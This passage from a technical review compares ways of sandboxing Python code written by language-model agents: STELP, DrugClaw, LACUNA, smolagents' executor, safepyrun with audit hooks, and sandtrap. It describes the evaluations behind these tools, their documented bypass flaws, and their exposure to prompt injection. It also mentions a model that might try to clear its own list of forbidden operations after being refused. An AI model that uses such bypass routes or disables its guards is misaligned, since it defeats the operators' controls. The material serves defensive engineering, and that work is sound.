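Meta's own figures are somewhat better. Meta researchers labelled 50 model outputs in each language by hand for *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). CodeShield's detector found 79% of the insecure outputs, and 96% of its warnings were correct. On this evidence, an allow-list for a narrow task catches more than a search for known bad patterns. A developer deciding whether to use generated code in a product would still need a scanner, because a program can follow all of STELP's rules and still contain an exploitable weakness.

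### How well the evidence holds up

The developers wrote STELP's configuration by hand, granting only the permissions that the benchmark's safe samples needed to run, and then adjusted it slightly. The allow rate of 0.981 therefore shows how well the configuration fits programs the developers already had. The rate would probably be lower for programs they had not seen, but the benchmark does not measure how much lower.

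HumanEval solutions are also unusually easy to protect. They calculate a result from some values and return it, without needing files, a network or tools, so a policy can ban `open` without blocking any legitimate solution. An agent that tidies a folder of documents has to open and delete files, and a harmful script would call the same functions with different paths. The policy then has to check the arguments, which InjectedHumanEval doesn't test.

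Llama generated the unsafe samples from short descriptions and one-line examples. The prompt specified basic Python that the `ast` library could parse easily. Llama received no feedback on whether STELP had blocked its code and had no chance to revise it. If further samples came from the same process, 470 samples without a miss would put the miss rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker, who can keep trying programs until one gets through.

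A benchmark of this sort would be unlikely to expose flaws like those in RestrictedPython, such as a check that left out one kind of parameter. STELP's test configuration permits the `string` module, whose formatting class let submitted code bypass RestrictedPython's guards in 2026. Anyone copying the configuration into a host program would need to check how STELP handles that class.

The developers also tested whether STELP changes what harmless programs do. It produced the expected output for all 361 programs they took from a public dataset, which is good evidence that its functions imitate Python correctly for the syntax they cover. But the developers chose these programs because the configuration could run them, so the perfect score doesn't measure how much ordinary Python STELP would refuse.

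### The cost in time

To measure the delay, the developers ran 262 programs 30 times each with STELP and with plain `exec`. The median program took 0.19 milliseconds longer with STELP. The mean was 4.93 milliseconds because a few programs slowed down a great deal. The worst took 520 milliseconds longer, about 40% of the time added across all 262. That exceeds the 200 milliseconds the safety configuration allows a program to run, so the developers presumably set a longer limit for this test.

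*STELP* also lists the added time for single statements, from 0.046 milliseconds for an import to 0.110 for a `while` loop. An assignment takes 0.049 milliseconds longer. If that delay applies each time the assignment runs, 10,000 assignments in a loop would add 490 milliseconds, not counting the time added by the loop itself. Plain Python runs such a loop in about a millisecond. The 200-millisecond limit would stop the program after about 4,000 assignments, before it reached the limit of 100,000 iterations.

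Part of the 0.049 milliseconds listed for one assignment is probably a fixed delay that occurs once per program rather than with every statement. The least affected program in the test took only 0.05 milliseconds longer in total, about the delay listed for one assignment. The median program's delay equals that of about four assignments, and most programs presumably run more than four statements. Even so, the 520-millisecond case suggests that some programs become much slower.

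The developers argue that the delay rarely matters because agents spend most of their time waiting for tools and networks. That seems right for a script that makes ten calls to online services, but not for one that processes a large table row by row.

### DrugClaw and SpatialClaw: refusing without rewriting

Two systems from June 2026 check the tree but run the code as the model wrote it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, describe an agent that answers questions about medicines from official databases and research literature. Each database has a "skill", a Python class that retrieves records, and a model writes a short program to call it. DrugClaw rejects the program if the tree contains any of these nine node types:

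```
While            With        AsyncWith
AsyncFor         ClassDef    AsyncFunctionDef
Global           Nonlocal    Lambda
```

The program may import only `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, and it gets a short list of built-ins without `open`, `eval` or `exec`. DrugClaw stops any program that exceeds a time limit. It also wraps the skill in a proxy object that blocks access to Python's introspection attributes, but the proxy covers only the skill. A host program that might run hostile code would need to forbid those attributes on every object, which a check of the tree can do.

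DrugClaw uses a deny-list for syntax and STELP uses an allow-list, so if a new version of Python adds a node type, only DrugClaw would let it through. DrugClaw also still needs its time limit, because banning `while` doesn't guarantee that a program ends, and a `for` loop over an enormous range can run just as long.

Wang and colleagues report that DrugClaw rejected fewer than 1% of the programs and that fewer than 0.5% of skill calls timed out. So strict rules cause few problems when all the programs are short and do much the same thing. These runs included no attacks, so the low rejection rate is no evidence that DrugClaw would stop one.

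SpatialClaw, from the chip company NVIDIA, answers questions about distances and movement in images and video. Its model writes one block of code at a time in a Python session that keeps its variables between blocks. The system checks each block's syntax tree before running it and rejects code that accesses files or the network, uses `exec` or `eval`, or directly imports libraries that control the graphics processor. SpatialClaw can ban file access because it loads the video frames into memory beforehand and the model submits its answer by calling a function.

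### Telling the model what went wrong

When STELP stops a program, it collects the error, its location and the rule the program broke. A second language model, Llama 3 70B in the developers' test, turns these into a short instruction for the model that wrote the program. The instruction might include the reason for the failure, such as a call to `__import__`, which isn't allowed, and a request for a version without that call. The first model then tries again.

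On InjectedHumanEval, this process repaired 90.2% of samples in under two retries. About 8% took more than ten, which the developers attributed to the model's limited ability to solve the task. The samples were easy to repair because each was a working solution with harmful code inserted, and deleting that code would usually be enough. Rephrasing the code won't help if an agent's task requires a forbidden function.

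*SpatialClaw* does not use the second model and returns the name of the forbidden module, function or pattern as an error. If a permitted block fails while it is running, the system shortens the error message to its last line and the line of code that caused it. It also removes the later lines, which never ran, from the conversation to show the model how far the block got. After too many failures in a row, SpatialClaw stops using code and prompts the model to answer directly from the images.

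If DrugClaw rejects a program, or the program fails, it calls the skill's standard retrieval function with the original question instead of requesting a repair. This is simple and dependable, but it works only because each program refines something a fixed function can already do.

The benefit of feedback seems to depend on the model. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested a method that interrupts a model as it writes code if an analyser finds a risky pattern. On one benchmark, the method solved 25.0% of the cases and broke 5.5% with DeepSeek-flash, but solved 6.5% and broke 16.9% with Qwen2.5-72B. STELP gives feedback after the program has failed, which may be easier for a model to use, but its repair rate comes from a single model family.

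Feedback can also help an attacker. If a model is following injected instructions, the feedback shows which rule blocked its code, and the model can try again. STELP's feedback prompt includes whatever the program printed, so text from a hostile web page could also reach the second model. An operator could reduce these risks by returning only a fixed message for each rule and ending the task after several refusals.

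### Programs that stop halfway

When STELP stops the Wikipedia program at its last line, the program has already added its record to the database. If the model submits a corrected version and STELP runs it from the beginning, it may add the record twice. DrugClaw and SpatialClaw avoid this when they reject a program based on its syntax, because none of it has run yet.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) makes this objection to every system that discovers errors only while the code is running. The system it presents, also called LACUNA, uses Scala, whose compiler checks the type of every value before a program starts. The host program asks the model for code that produces a certain type, such as an integer or a list of names. LACUNA compiles that code with the variables and tools available where it will run. If anything fails to compile, none of it runs, and the compiler's error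 messages go back to the model.

In the LACUNA example, the balance starts at 100, and the host asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an integer. The model's code subtracts 50 correctly but returns a sentence instead of a number. In Python, the subtraction would take effect before any check caught the wrong type, and a second attempt would subtract another 50. LACUNA rejects both lines together, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

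An optional part of the compiler also tracks permissions. A program can use a file or a network connection only if the host has given it a value that stands for that permission, and the program can't keep the value for later. In tests with prompt injection, attackers still achieved their goal in 8 of 1,898 trials. Zhao and colleagues point out that the protection depends on how narrowly the developer grants permissions.

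The strictness has drawbacks. On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the programs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and questions needed 0.7 retries on average. On customer-service tasks for a shop, it rejected 22.4%. On telecom tasks, it rejected 89% of the programs from a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Across all 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par".

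The objection is sound, but it also applies in part to LACUNA. A program that compiles can still fail halfway because a server is down or a file is missing, and the actions it has already taken are not undone. A type check also can't settle every policy question, such as whether a script may delete a particular file, because all file paths have the same type. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy doesn't carry over to Python, because Python has no compiler that enforces types.

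A Python host program can still make code less likely to stop halfway by checking the tree for forbidden names and modules before running anything. The guard functions would then handle only what depends on run-time values. This check would have caught the `__import__` call in STELP's example. It would miss disguised calls, but the guard functions would still be there to stop those.

The host program can also hold back actions that it can't undo. The toy guard from the first section could put deletions in a queue:

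```python
pending = []

def _call(func, /, *args, **kwargs):
    if func is os.remove:
        if not may_delete(*args, **kwargs):
            raise PermissionError("policy forbids deleting this file")
        pending.append((args, kwargs))
        return None
    return func(*args, **kwargs)

exec(code, {"_call": _call})
for args, kwargs in pending:
    os.remove(*args, **kwargs)
```

`code` stands for the compiled, rewritten script. If the guard refuses any deletion, `exec` raises an exception before the final loop, so no files are deleted. Otherwise, the loop deletes the files after the script finishes. One deletion could still fail after others have succeeded, but a policy refusal no longer leaves only some of the files deleted.

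Queuing works for deletions because scripts rarely use the result, although a "deleted" file would still be there if the script checked for it. Queuing works less well for a flight booking, where the next line may use the confirmation number.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. Its system keeps changes to local data reversible and holds back actions on outside services. It checks the combined sequence of actions before making the changes permanent and releasing the held actions. This can reveal problems that no single call would, such as a program that reads a private file and then sends an email.

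If an action can't wait, the host program can try to reverse it afterwards. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating an agent's task like a database transaction. If the task doesn't meet its conditions, the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them with new actions that cancel earlier ones, such as a refund for a payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces compensation to an older database technique, the saga, which splits a long transaction into small steps and gives each step an operation that undoes it.

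Many actions have no such operation. A sent email, for example, can only be followed by a correction. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that effects on outside systems often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't control those systems. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. A STELP operator would therefore have to build most of the rollback support separately for each tool.

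## smolagents: executing the tree node by node

STELP turns each node into a function call and then has Python run the rewritten program. A tree interpreter instead carries out each operation when it reaches the node, without producing a new program. The AI company Hugging Face includes such an interpreter in smolagents, an open-source library for building agents, first released in December 2024. The library's `CodeAgent` class has a language model write its actions as Python code. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, this code runs by default on the user's own machine, in the library's tree interpreter, `LocalPythonExecutor`.

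### How a tree interpreter works

A tree interpreter has an evaluation function for each type of node it supports. This simplified version, which is not smolagents' own code, supports three:

```python
def evaluate_constant(node, state):
    return node.value

def evaluate_name(node, state):
    return state[node.id]

def evaluate_call(node, state):
    func = evaluate(node.func, state)
    args = [evaluate(arg, state) for arg in node.args]
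    return func(*args)

HANDLERS = {
    ast.Constant: evaluate_constant,
    ast.Name: evaluate_name,
    ast.Call: evaluate_call,
}

def evaluate(node, state):
    if type(node) not in HANDLERS:
        raise InterpreterError(f"{type(node).__name__} is not supported")
    result = HANDLERS[type(node)](node, state)
    check_value(result)
    return result
```

Suppose the host program calls `evaluate` on the tree for `len("notes.txt")` and has stored Python's `len` in the dictionary `state`. The node's type is `Call`, so `evaluate` passes it to `evaluate_call`. `evaluate_call` then calls `evaluate` on the name `len`, which gives the function, and on the constant, which gives the string. It calls the function with the string and returns 9. After each evaluation, `check_value` inspects the result and raises an exception if the policy forbids it.

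Evaluating `1 + 3` would stop with an error because `HANDLERS` has no entry for `BinOp`, the node type of an addition. Someone would have to write a function for additions before the expression could run.

`LocalPythonExecutor` applies the same method to much more of the language. Besides its own `evaluate_call`, it has functions such as `evaluate_with` for `with` statements and `evaluate_augassign` for statements such as `x += 1`. It also keeps variables between runs, so an agent can load a table in one step and work on it in the next.

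### Imports, returned values and limits

By default, the submitted code may import only 11 standard modules, including `math`, `re`, `random` and `datetime`. A developer can allow more through the `additional_authorized_imports` setting. The file-deletion script from the first section would stop at `import os`, before opening or deleting anything. The error message includes the offending line and the list of permitted modules, so the model can write a version without `os`. If the import came later in the script, the earlier lines would already have taken effect, as they do in STELP.

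The permitted module `random` holds a reference to the forbidden `os`. In February 2025 Hugging Face dealt with this by comparing submodule names with a list of dangerous patterns. By April the maintainers had added a check that inspects the result of every evaluation and raises an error if it finds a dangerous module or function. Hugging Face gave `subprocess`, `shutil`, `exec` and `os.system` as examples. Code that tries to get `os` from `random` now stops with the message "Forbidden access to module: os".

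Like routing calls through a guard function, this check works whatever name the script uses for the object. But it is a deny-list, whereas the import rule is an allow-list.

The executor also limits how long code can run. It stops a `while` loop after a million iterations and caps the total number of elementary operations. These limits count only steps in the submitted code, so a call to a library function adds just a few steps even if the function runs for an hour. A separate time limit covers such calls. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, it is 30 seconds by default, and the developer can change it or turn it off.

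### Advantages over rewriting

The interpreter runs only the types of node that it has a function for. RestrictedPython also rejects node types it doesn't support, but once its transformer accepts a node, Python compiles everything in it, including any fields the transformer didn't check. The transformer used to miss positional-only parameters, for example. If the developers of a tree interpreter overlook a field, the interpreter ignores it. The submitted code may then fail or give a wrong answer, but it gains no extra access.

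Names are also easier to protect. In the small interpreter above, a script's variables are stored in `state` and the evaluation functions are outside it, so a script could name a variable `evaluate_call` without replacing the real function. RestrictedPython relies on its ban on underscore names for the same protection.

A tree interpreter can also leave out whatever its users don't need. asteval, an interpreter for mathematical expressions in scientific software, doesn't allow classes and allows imports only if the host program enables them. It omits many features for safety. For example, code without an `import` statement can't import `os` or `sys`. IPython's *Module* documents an even smaller evaluator that rejects assignments, function definitions and loops to avoid side effects in the interactive shell IPython.

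Hugging Face can't make its interpreter that small, because an agent's scripts need loops, functions and libraries. Every feature the maintainers add requires another evaluation function, and any of these functions can lack a check.

### Real objects in the host's process

The last line of `evaluate_call` in the example is `return func(*args)`, so the executor, like RestrictedPython, doesn't check what happens inside an allowed library. Hugging Face gives the image library Pillow as an example. A script allowed to edit images can also save them, and saving thousands could fill the disk without breaking any of the executor's rules.

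The interpreter's values are also ordinary Python objects in the host program's process, so it has to block introspection just as a rewriter does. Monty, a separate interpreter, avoids this by keeping the host's objects out of the submitted code.

### From "more secure" to "not a security sandbox"

In the project's first weeks, Hugging Face described the interpreter as "more secure" than the standard one and "designed for security", though "not watertight". By February 2025 it was calling the interpreter "a first layer of security" in the tutorial and warning that only isolation from the local environment would make generated code secure to run. In both versions, Hugging Face said its team had used the interpreter for many purposes without seeing any damage, which is reasonable evidence about mistakes but not about attacks.

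The tutorial for version 1.13.0, from April 2025, listed four sources of harmful code: model error, a compromised model, prompt injection, and attackers using a public agent. Yet it claimed that the targeted attacks it discussed would require a compromised model, and that a well-known model from a trusted provider was unlikely to be compromised.

The first official record of a smolagents flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), became public that summer. It describes a failure to restrict what code could do with authorised modules and functions, which let the code run arbitrary commands on the host. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.6 out of 10 and lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. According to PyPI, that version had come out two months earlier, on 27 May 2025.

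The second flaw, also rated 7.6, was an incomplete check on attributes with double underscores. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.21.0 on 7 August 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) states that an attacker would need prompt injection to exploit it. An outsider could therefore get past the executor even with a reputable model, contrary to the tutorial's claim in April. When Hugging Face announced version 1.21.0, it advertised the improved safety but warned that the executor was "not fully isolated" and recommended a remote executor for untrusted code.

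The third record, from 27 March 2026, covers an incomplete fix for the second flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, submitted code could still inject code of its own through the functions that evaluate calls, `with` statements and statements such as `x += 1`. The record rates the severity at 5.3, lists no fix for the remaining problem, and states that Hugging Face didn't respond to the reporter.

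Seven weeks later, the project gave a much blunter warning. In *smolagents 1.25.0*, the description published with the 14 May release, Roucher (2026) wrote that the executor "can be bypassed and must not be used as a security boundary". But in the reference pages for the same version, Hugging Face still called the executor "suitable for running untrusted code". It replaced that phrase in the pages for version 1.26.0, from mid-2026, with the statement that the executor "is not a security sandbox".

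The executor had become stricter in the meantime, with a new check on values and a better one on attributes, but the maintainers had changed their view of how much protection these checks could give. The warning was in the tutorial from the start, but a developer who read only the reference page for version 1.25.0 would have got the opposite advice.

### Whether the third flaw is still open

There is no sign of a fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) listed no solution on 21 May, a week after version 1.25.0 came out, although its range of affected versions ended with a development version of 1.25.0. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), updated on 26 October, lists no fixed version either.

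Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* lists a medium-severity code injection flaw in version 1.26.0, the newest release in the project's documentation. The flaw arises because the executor misses some code that Python runs implicitly, and there is no fix. Snyk, a company that sells security software, gives no CVE number for it. It is probably the same flaw, since the affected versions begin with 1.21.0, the release that contained the incomplete repair.

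Severity scores for these flaws differ between databases. Tenable scores the third flaw 5.3 under the newest version of the scoring system and 10, the maximum, under the previous one. GitLab gives it 6.3. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) gives the first flaw 9.9 instead of 7.6. The higher scores reflect the assumption that an attack needs no user action and can cause damage beyond the vulnerable component. That assumption fits an agent that reads web pages unattended on a server full of credentials, but the lower scores are more realistic for an agent in an otherwise empty container.

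The maintainers may have decided not to fix every bypass. If the executor isn't a security boundary, a bypass doesn't break any promise they made, and the remedy is to run the agent somewhere else. That position is defensible when users have several sandboxes to choose from, but it is harder to defend while the local executor remains the default. The first example in Hugging Face's *smolagents*, the front page of the mid-2026 documentation, creates a `CodeAgent` without choosing a remote executor, so anyone who copies it runs the model's code locally.

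### Authorising additional imports

The protection also depends on the developer leaving the list of imports alone. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, advises against extending it. In Williams's view, the model's throwaway code should only call tools and do logic, arithmetic and text processing. If an agent needs a database or an online service, the developer should write a specific tool for it with its own constraints.

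Williams was more concerned about data libraries that look harmless than about obviously risky modules such as `os` and `subprocess`. His example came from Hugging Face's own course on agents, which more than 100,000 people had signed up for. One lesson gave no warning when it authorised six extra packages, including NumPy and the table-processing library pandas, both of which can read and write files. Williams found that an agent with these permissions could read and create files on the host, though not on every attempt, and pointed out that those files might include the agent's own source code.

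GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026), a record from February 2026, supports the advice. It describes a flaw in version 1.24.0 where the executor didn't filter requests that code made through an authorised network library, so the code could contact internal services that outsiders can't reach. Snyk rates the flaw as medium and lists no fix. A narrow tool would largely avoid the problem. If an agent only needs weather forecasts, the developer can give it a function that takes a city's name and always contacts the same weather service, so the model's code can't supply another address.

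Williams recommends `LocalPythonExecutor` for development and a container or remote sandbox for production. He also advises sanitising prompts and tool responses and monitoring what the code does. Sanitising is probably the least dependable of these measures, because injected instructions can look like ordinary text.

### The recommended remote executors

Hugging Face now recommends four places to run the code. Blaxel, E2B and Modal provide cloud sandboxes, while Docker runs containers on the developer's own machines. The *smolagents documentation* marks Blaxel as recommended in its list of installation extras. Blaxel's virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds, which weakens the objection of STELP's developers to container startup time. However, the code and its results still cross the network. Version 1.25.0 also offered a WebAssembly sandbox, but Hugging Face no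 longer lists it in the reference for 1.26.0.

With a remote executor, the agent's main loop runs on the developer's machine and calls the model from there. It sends the generated code to the sandbox and receives only the output. The tutorial's Docker example limits the container to 512 megabytes of memory, half a processor and 100 processes, and runs the code as a user with minimal privileges. The memory limit would stop a script from exhausting the host's memory, whichever library it used.

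When one agent manages others, the generated code may call another agent, which needs to call a model, but the sandbox has no credentials for that. The tutorial's solution in April 2025 was to run all the agents inside the sandbox and pass in the access token. Hostile code in the sandbox could then read the token, so the developer should use one with few permissions and a low spending limit.

The connection between the sandbox and the host also needs protection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) records that the remote executor loaded data in Python's pickle format without validating it. Snyk rates the flaw as high severity. Loading pickle data can run code, so a malicious result from the sandbox could run code in the host program. In versions 1.25.0 and 1.26.0, the executor by default accepts only JSON, which can hold text, numbers and lists but no code. Developers can still turn pickle on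 to transfer other types of object, and Snyk lists no version as fixed.

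## safepyrun: from rewriting to checks inside the interpreter

safepyrun, a tool from the AI company Answer.AI, runs a language model's code inside the user's own live Python session, so that the code can work on the objects already there, such as a large table, a trained model or an open database connection in a notebook. The remote executors that Hugging Face recommends are of little use for this, because they return a program's output as JSON by default, and JSON can't carry a database connection.

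Howard (2026) argues in *safepyrun 0.2.11* that AI-generated code often needs the user's files, libraries, running processes and data. A container cuts the code off from them until someone mounts the folders and installs the libraries again. Mounting folders doesn't give the code access to variables, which exist only in the running process's memory.

safepyrun gives the code direct access to the user's variables and adds the variables that the code creates to the session:

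```python
python = RunPython()
await python('counts_ = {"a": 1, "b": 2}')
counts_    # {'a': 1, 'b': 2}
```

A new function or module can't replace an existing variable unless its name ends with an underscore. But a new table can replace an old one, so a model that reuses the name `df` may overwrite the user's data.

### The rewriting version

The first releases of safepyrun used RestrictedPython, which sends attribute reads and assignments through guard functions. safepyrun extended RestrictedPython's transformer with its own class, `SafeTransformer`, and supplied the guard functions that RestrictedPython leaves to the host program.

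According to *safepython*, the documentation page for this version, the guard `_getattr_` returned ordinary values and functions on the allow-list unchanged. For any other function, it returned a wrapper that the code could print or inspect but not call. A script could print `os.unlink`, which does the same as `os.remove`, but calling it raised a `PermissionError`.

According to PyPI's *safepyrun*, which describes version 0.0.24, the allow-list had two parts. Answer.AI had reviewed a large part of the standard library, including `re`, `json`, `math` and the read-only methods of `pathlib`. Users registered everything else with `allow`:

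```python
allow(greet)
allow({np.ndarray: ['mean', 'reshape', 'tolist']})
```

The first line permits one of the user's own functions, and the second permits three methods of NumPy arrays. This is much narrower than Agenta's permission for all of NumPy, but the user has to name each method the model might need.

Assignments went through the other guard, `_write_`. Even `d["x"] = 1` raised an error unless the host had registered dictionaries with `allow_write_types`. The host had to permit methods that change an object, such as `append`, as functions.

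### Confining writes to named directories

For functions that write files, `_getattr_` returned a wrapper that checked the destination when the code called the function. The user lists the permitted directories in the `ok_dests` setting, and a write policy specifies where to find the destination. `PosAllowPolicy` checks one argument of the call, `PathWritePolicy` checks the path object whose method the code calls, and `OpenWritePolicy` checks calls to `open` that allow writing.

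The documentation gives these examples:

| `ok_dests` | Submitted code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp` | `Path('/tmp/test_write.txt').write_text('hello')` | Writes the file |
| `/tmp` | `Path('/etc/evil.txt').write_text('bad')` | `PermissionError` |
| `/tmp` | `open('/root/bad.txt', 'w')` | `PermissionError` |
| `/tmp` | `open('/etc/passwd', 'r').read(10)` | Reads the file |
| `/tmp` | `shutil.copy('/tmp/test_write.txt', '/root/bad.txt')` | `PermissionError` |
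| `.` (the current directory) | `Path('test_cwd_ok.txt').write_text('hello')` | Writes the file |
| `.` | `Path('subdir/../../escape.txt').write_text('bad')` | `PermissionError` |

The last path starts inside the current directory but leads out of it, so checking only its first few characters would have missed the problem. Users can also write their own policies. One example in the documentation allows `.csv` and `.json` files but refuses `/tmp/script.sh`, so the model can save data but not scripts.

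Write policies don't limit which files code can read. The early releases also let code fetch web pages with `httpx.get`, and their description called both reading and fetching "actually fine". That is reasonable if the only danger is the model making mistakes, but if a web page can inject instructions, these two permissions may be enough to send a private file to an outsider.

### How audit hooks work

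Later versions of safepyrun rely on audit hooks, which Python added in version 3.8. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed them to make the interpreter's actions visible to logging and security tools. The interpreter and the standard library raise an event when a program is about to do something sensitive, such as open a file, import a module, compile code, start a process or connect to a network address. Python's *Audit events table* lists the events and their arguments.

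A program registers a hook with `sys.addaudithook`, and Python then calls it with the name and arguments of every event. This hook would protect the file in the first section's example:

```python
import sys

def hook(event, args):
    if event == "os.remove" and not may_delete(args[0]):
        raise PermissionError("policy forbids deleting this file")

sys.addaudithook(hook)
```

Python waits for the hook to return before it deletes the file. If the hook raises an exception, Python abandons the deletion and the script receives the error. No program can remove a hook once it is in place.

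The hook detects a deletion however the script is written, because the function that deletes the file raises the event itself. A script can rename that function `tidy`, look it up with `getattr` or use `Path("notes.txt").unlink()`, and Python still raises the `os.remove` event. The same happens when a library deletes a temporary file. Calling a reference to `os.remove` that the script saved before the host added the hook also triggers the event, although it would escape run-time patching.

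### What changed by version 0.2.11

Version 0.0.26 still used RestrictedPython. Version 0.2.11, released on 5 November 2026, replaces that dependency with fastaudit, Answer.AI's package for enforcing a policy through audit hooks. The documentation changed gradually. At one stage its home page, *safepyrun*, still explained RestrictedPython, while the error messages in its examples already came from audit events. Howard gives no reason for the switch in his description of 0.2.11.

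The two versions differ in more than their mechanism:

| | Rewriting version | Version 0.2.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Code calls a function the user hasn't registered | Error | The function runs, but the hook checks its side effects |
| Effect of `allow(f)` | Code may call `f` | `f` may do things that the policy otherwise forbids |
| Writing files by default | Error | Works in the current directory and `/tmp` |
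| Fetching a web page with `httpx.get` | Works | Error, unless a trusted function does it |
| Defining functions and classes | Works | Error |

Howard illustrates the new role of `allow` with a function `echo` that starts another program. When submitted code calls `echo`, the hook refuses the event `subprocess.Popen`. After `allow(echo)`, the call succeeds, but the submitted code still can't start a program directly. Before refusing an operation, safepyrun searches the call stack (the chain of functions currently running) for one that the user trusts. It can also recover that function's arguments from the stack and apply a policy to them. An asynchronous function may no longer be on the stack when its work happens, so fastaudit keeps a separate record of active asynchronous calls.

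When code creates or deletes a file, fastaudit checks that the directory containing it is permitted, because the operation changes that directory (Answer.AI, 2026, *fastaudit 0.2.10*). It checks only the destination of a copy, but both the source and the destination of a move or rename. It doesn't protect against a symbolic link that already exists in a permitted directory and points elsewhere, because it assumes that the user's own folders are safe.

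Under these rules, the file-deletion script from the first section would run to the end, since `notes.txt` is in the current directory. The rewriting version would have refused `os.remove`. The new default protects the rest of the disk from a mistaken script but not the project the user is working on, where most mistakes would probably happen. Users who want more protection can set `ok_dests` to a separate output folder.

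### The remaining syntax check

safepyrun 0.2.11 still parses the submitted code and inspects its syntax tree, but it only accepts or refuses the code. It refuses code that does any of the following:

- imports `socket`, `importlib` or safepyrun itself
- defines a function or a class
- calls `exec`, `eval` or `compile`

The newer documentation page, also titled *safepython*, presents these as extra rules for the submitted code. They don't apply to the code inside the functions it calls, so a library can still define classes or use `eval`. An audit hook could not easily make that distinction, because Python raises the same `compile` event when it imports an ordinary module from source. Neither that page nor Howard's description explains why the check forbids these particular constructs.

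A host program can change the list of forbidden imports and lift the ban on definitions. The ban seems likely to make some attempts fail, since models often split longer scripts into functions.

### Coverage of library code

The main advantage of audit hooks is that they cover library code. In the rewriting version, someone had to review each library method before permitting it, and nothing checked what the method did while it ran. With 0.2.11, the model can use a Python library that nobody has reviewed, and the hook still blocks writes outside the permitted directories. Agenta and smolagents both had trouble with unchecked library code.

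Libraries written in compiled languages such as C or Rust can bypass audit events, just as they can bypass run-time patching, so the coverage is weaker for them. On Python 3.12 and later, fastaudit uses another interpreter feature, `sys.monitoring`, to detect calls into such libraries. It refuses these calls unless the user has trusted the caller or the library has declared the calls safe. NumPy, matplotlib and the core of pandas have such declarations, so the protection depends on those declarations being correct.

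For lxml, a library for processing XML, fastaudit permits ordinary calls but has a deny-list of five functions and methods known to write files.

### What an event leaves out

A program's purpose is harder to infer from an event than from the code. For example, when a script calls `shutil.copy`, the refusal message contains the event `shutil.copyfile`, which is raised by a function that `shutil.copy` calls. An `open` event contains a path and a mode, but doesn't show whether the script was saving a chart or overwriting a settings file. A network connection event contains the server's address but not the page the script requested.

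The documentation shows two ways to recover a web address. A policy can read it from the arguments of `httpx.get` on the call stack, or the host can supply a function that raises its own event, with the address as an argument, before making the request. Both take extra work for each kind of operation. Dower made a similar complaint about monitoring by the operating system, which can detect that a program has started listening on a port but not what led up to it. An audit hook provides access to more context, because it runs while the operation is waiting and the call stack is still available.

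Most changes to data in memory raise no event. Python raises one for a few sensitive assignments, such as replacing a function's code, but not for ordinary ones like `o.x = 2`. The rewriting version checked every assignment in the submitted code, and its description listed "overwriting important state" among the things to prevent. With 0.2.11, a script can delete a column from the user's table without triggering the hook. In a live session, this could destroy hours of unsaved work.

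### A guard in the same process

Dower wrote that people had often tried to sandbox Python from within and that "each past attempt has failed". He argued that this is difficult because Python itself needs the functions a sandbox has to restrict. Removing the ability to compile text, for example, would also stop Python from importing modules from source. He acknowledged that hooks allow "some level of sandboxing", but intended them mainly for logging.

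fastaudit deals with part of this difficulty by enforcing its rules only while the model's code is running. The user can still delete files or start programs from the same notebook. But the hook, its settings and the model's code all share one process, so hostile code can use introspection to look for ways around the guard.

Python's developers have warned several times against using audit hooks as a sandbox. A hacking contest in 2021 used them this way, which led to several reports to Python's security team. Stinner (2021) responded that the design explicitly excluded sandboxes, and Heimes (2021), who had approved the proposal, agreed. Python's *gh-87604* (2022) added to the official documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. fastaudit adds its hook this way. Hooks added from C are harder to bypass but require a custom build of Python, as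 Dower and Heimes (2019) explained in their conference talk *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*.

Answer.AI doesn't dispute any of this, and recommends a separate process, a container or a virtual machine for hostile code. The aim, according to PyPI's *fastaudit* on version 0.1.0, is to make "accidental overreach fail early with a useful error". For instance, the hook keeps its rules out of global variables because a model that has just received a `PermissionError` might try to clear the list of forbidden operations. Some gaps could matter even for well-meant code. fastaudit checks a path only when code opens a file, so a script can write to a file that the user already has open, wherever it is. A live session may well have such file objects among its variables.

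Under prompt injection, safepyrun 0.2.11 would run an outsider's code with access to the user's variables and to every file that the user can read. The early description of safepyrun justified the weaker protection on the grounds that a language model "is not a determined adversary", but that argument doesn't hold in this case.

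## sandtrap: rewritten code inside a restricted process

Code that gets past the guards in smolagents' local executor or in safepyrun runs inside the host program with all of the user's permissions. sandtrap, a Python package first released on 25 February 2026 according to PyPI (2026), rewrites the submitted code and can then run the result in a separate process, where the operating system blocks access to the network and most of the disk. A version released two days after the first added this second barrier, which is still off by default.

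sandtrap comes from the developer of agex, a library for building agents into existing Python applications. In mid-2026 the README of agex named sandtrap as the package that runs its agents' code, and described agex as a hobby project. The newest version, 0.14.0, has a different programming interface and runs code in workspaces from a package called nontainer.

### Rewriting and the allow-list

Like RestrictedPython, sandtrap rewrites the syntax tree and compiles the result to ordinary bytecode. An allow-list determines which modules the code may import and which attributes it may read. In agex, developers add to this list by registering a module or a function. agex's *Nearly Python*, a guide to the earlier interface, illustrates the effect with imports like these:

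```python
import pandas as pd          # works if the developer registered pandas
from pandas import read_csv  # fails if the registration left out read_csv
import os                    # fails unless the developer registered os
```

If the registration leaves out a function, the submitted code runs as if that function did not exist. agex also replaces the built-in functions `dir` and `help`, which models use to explore a library, with versions that list only permitted attributes.

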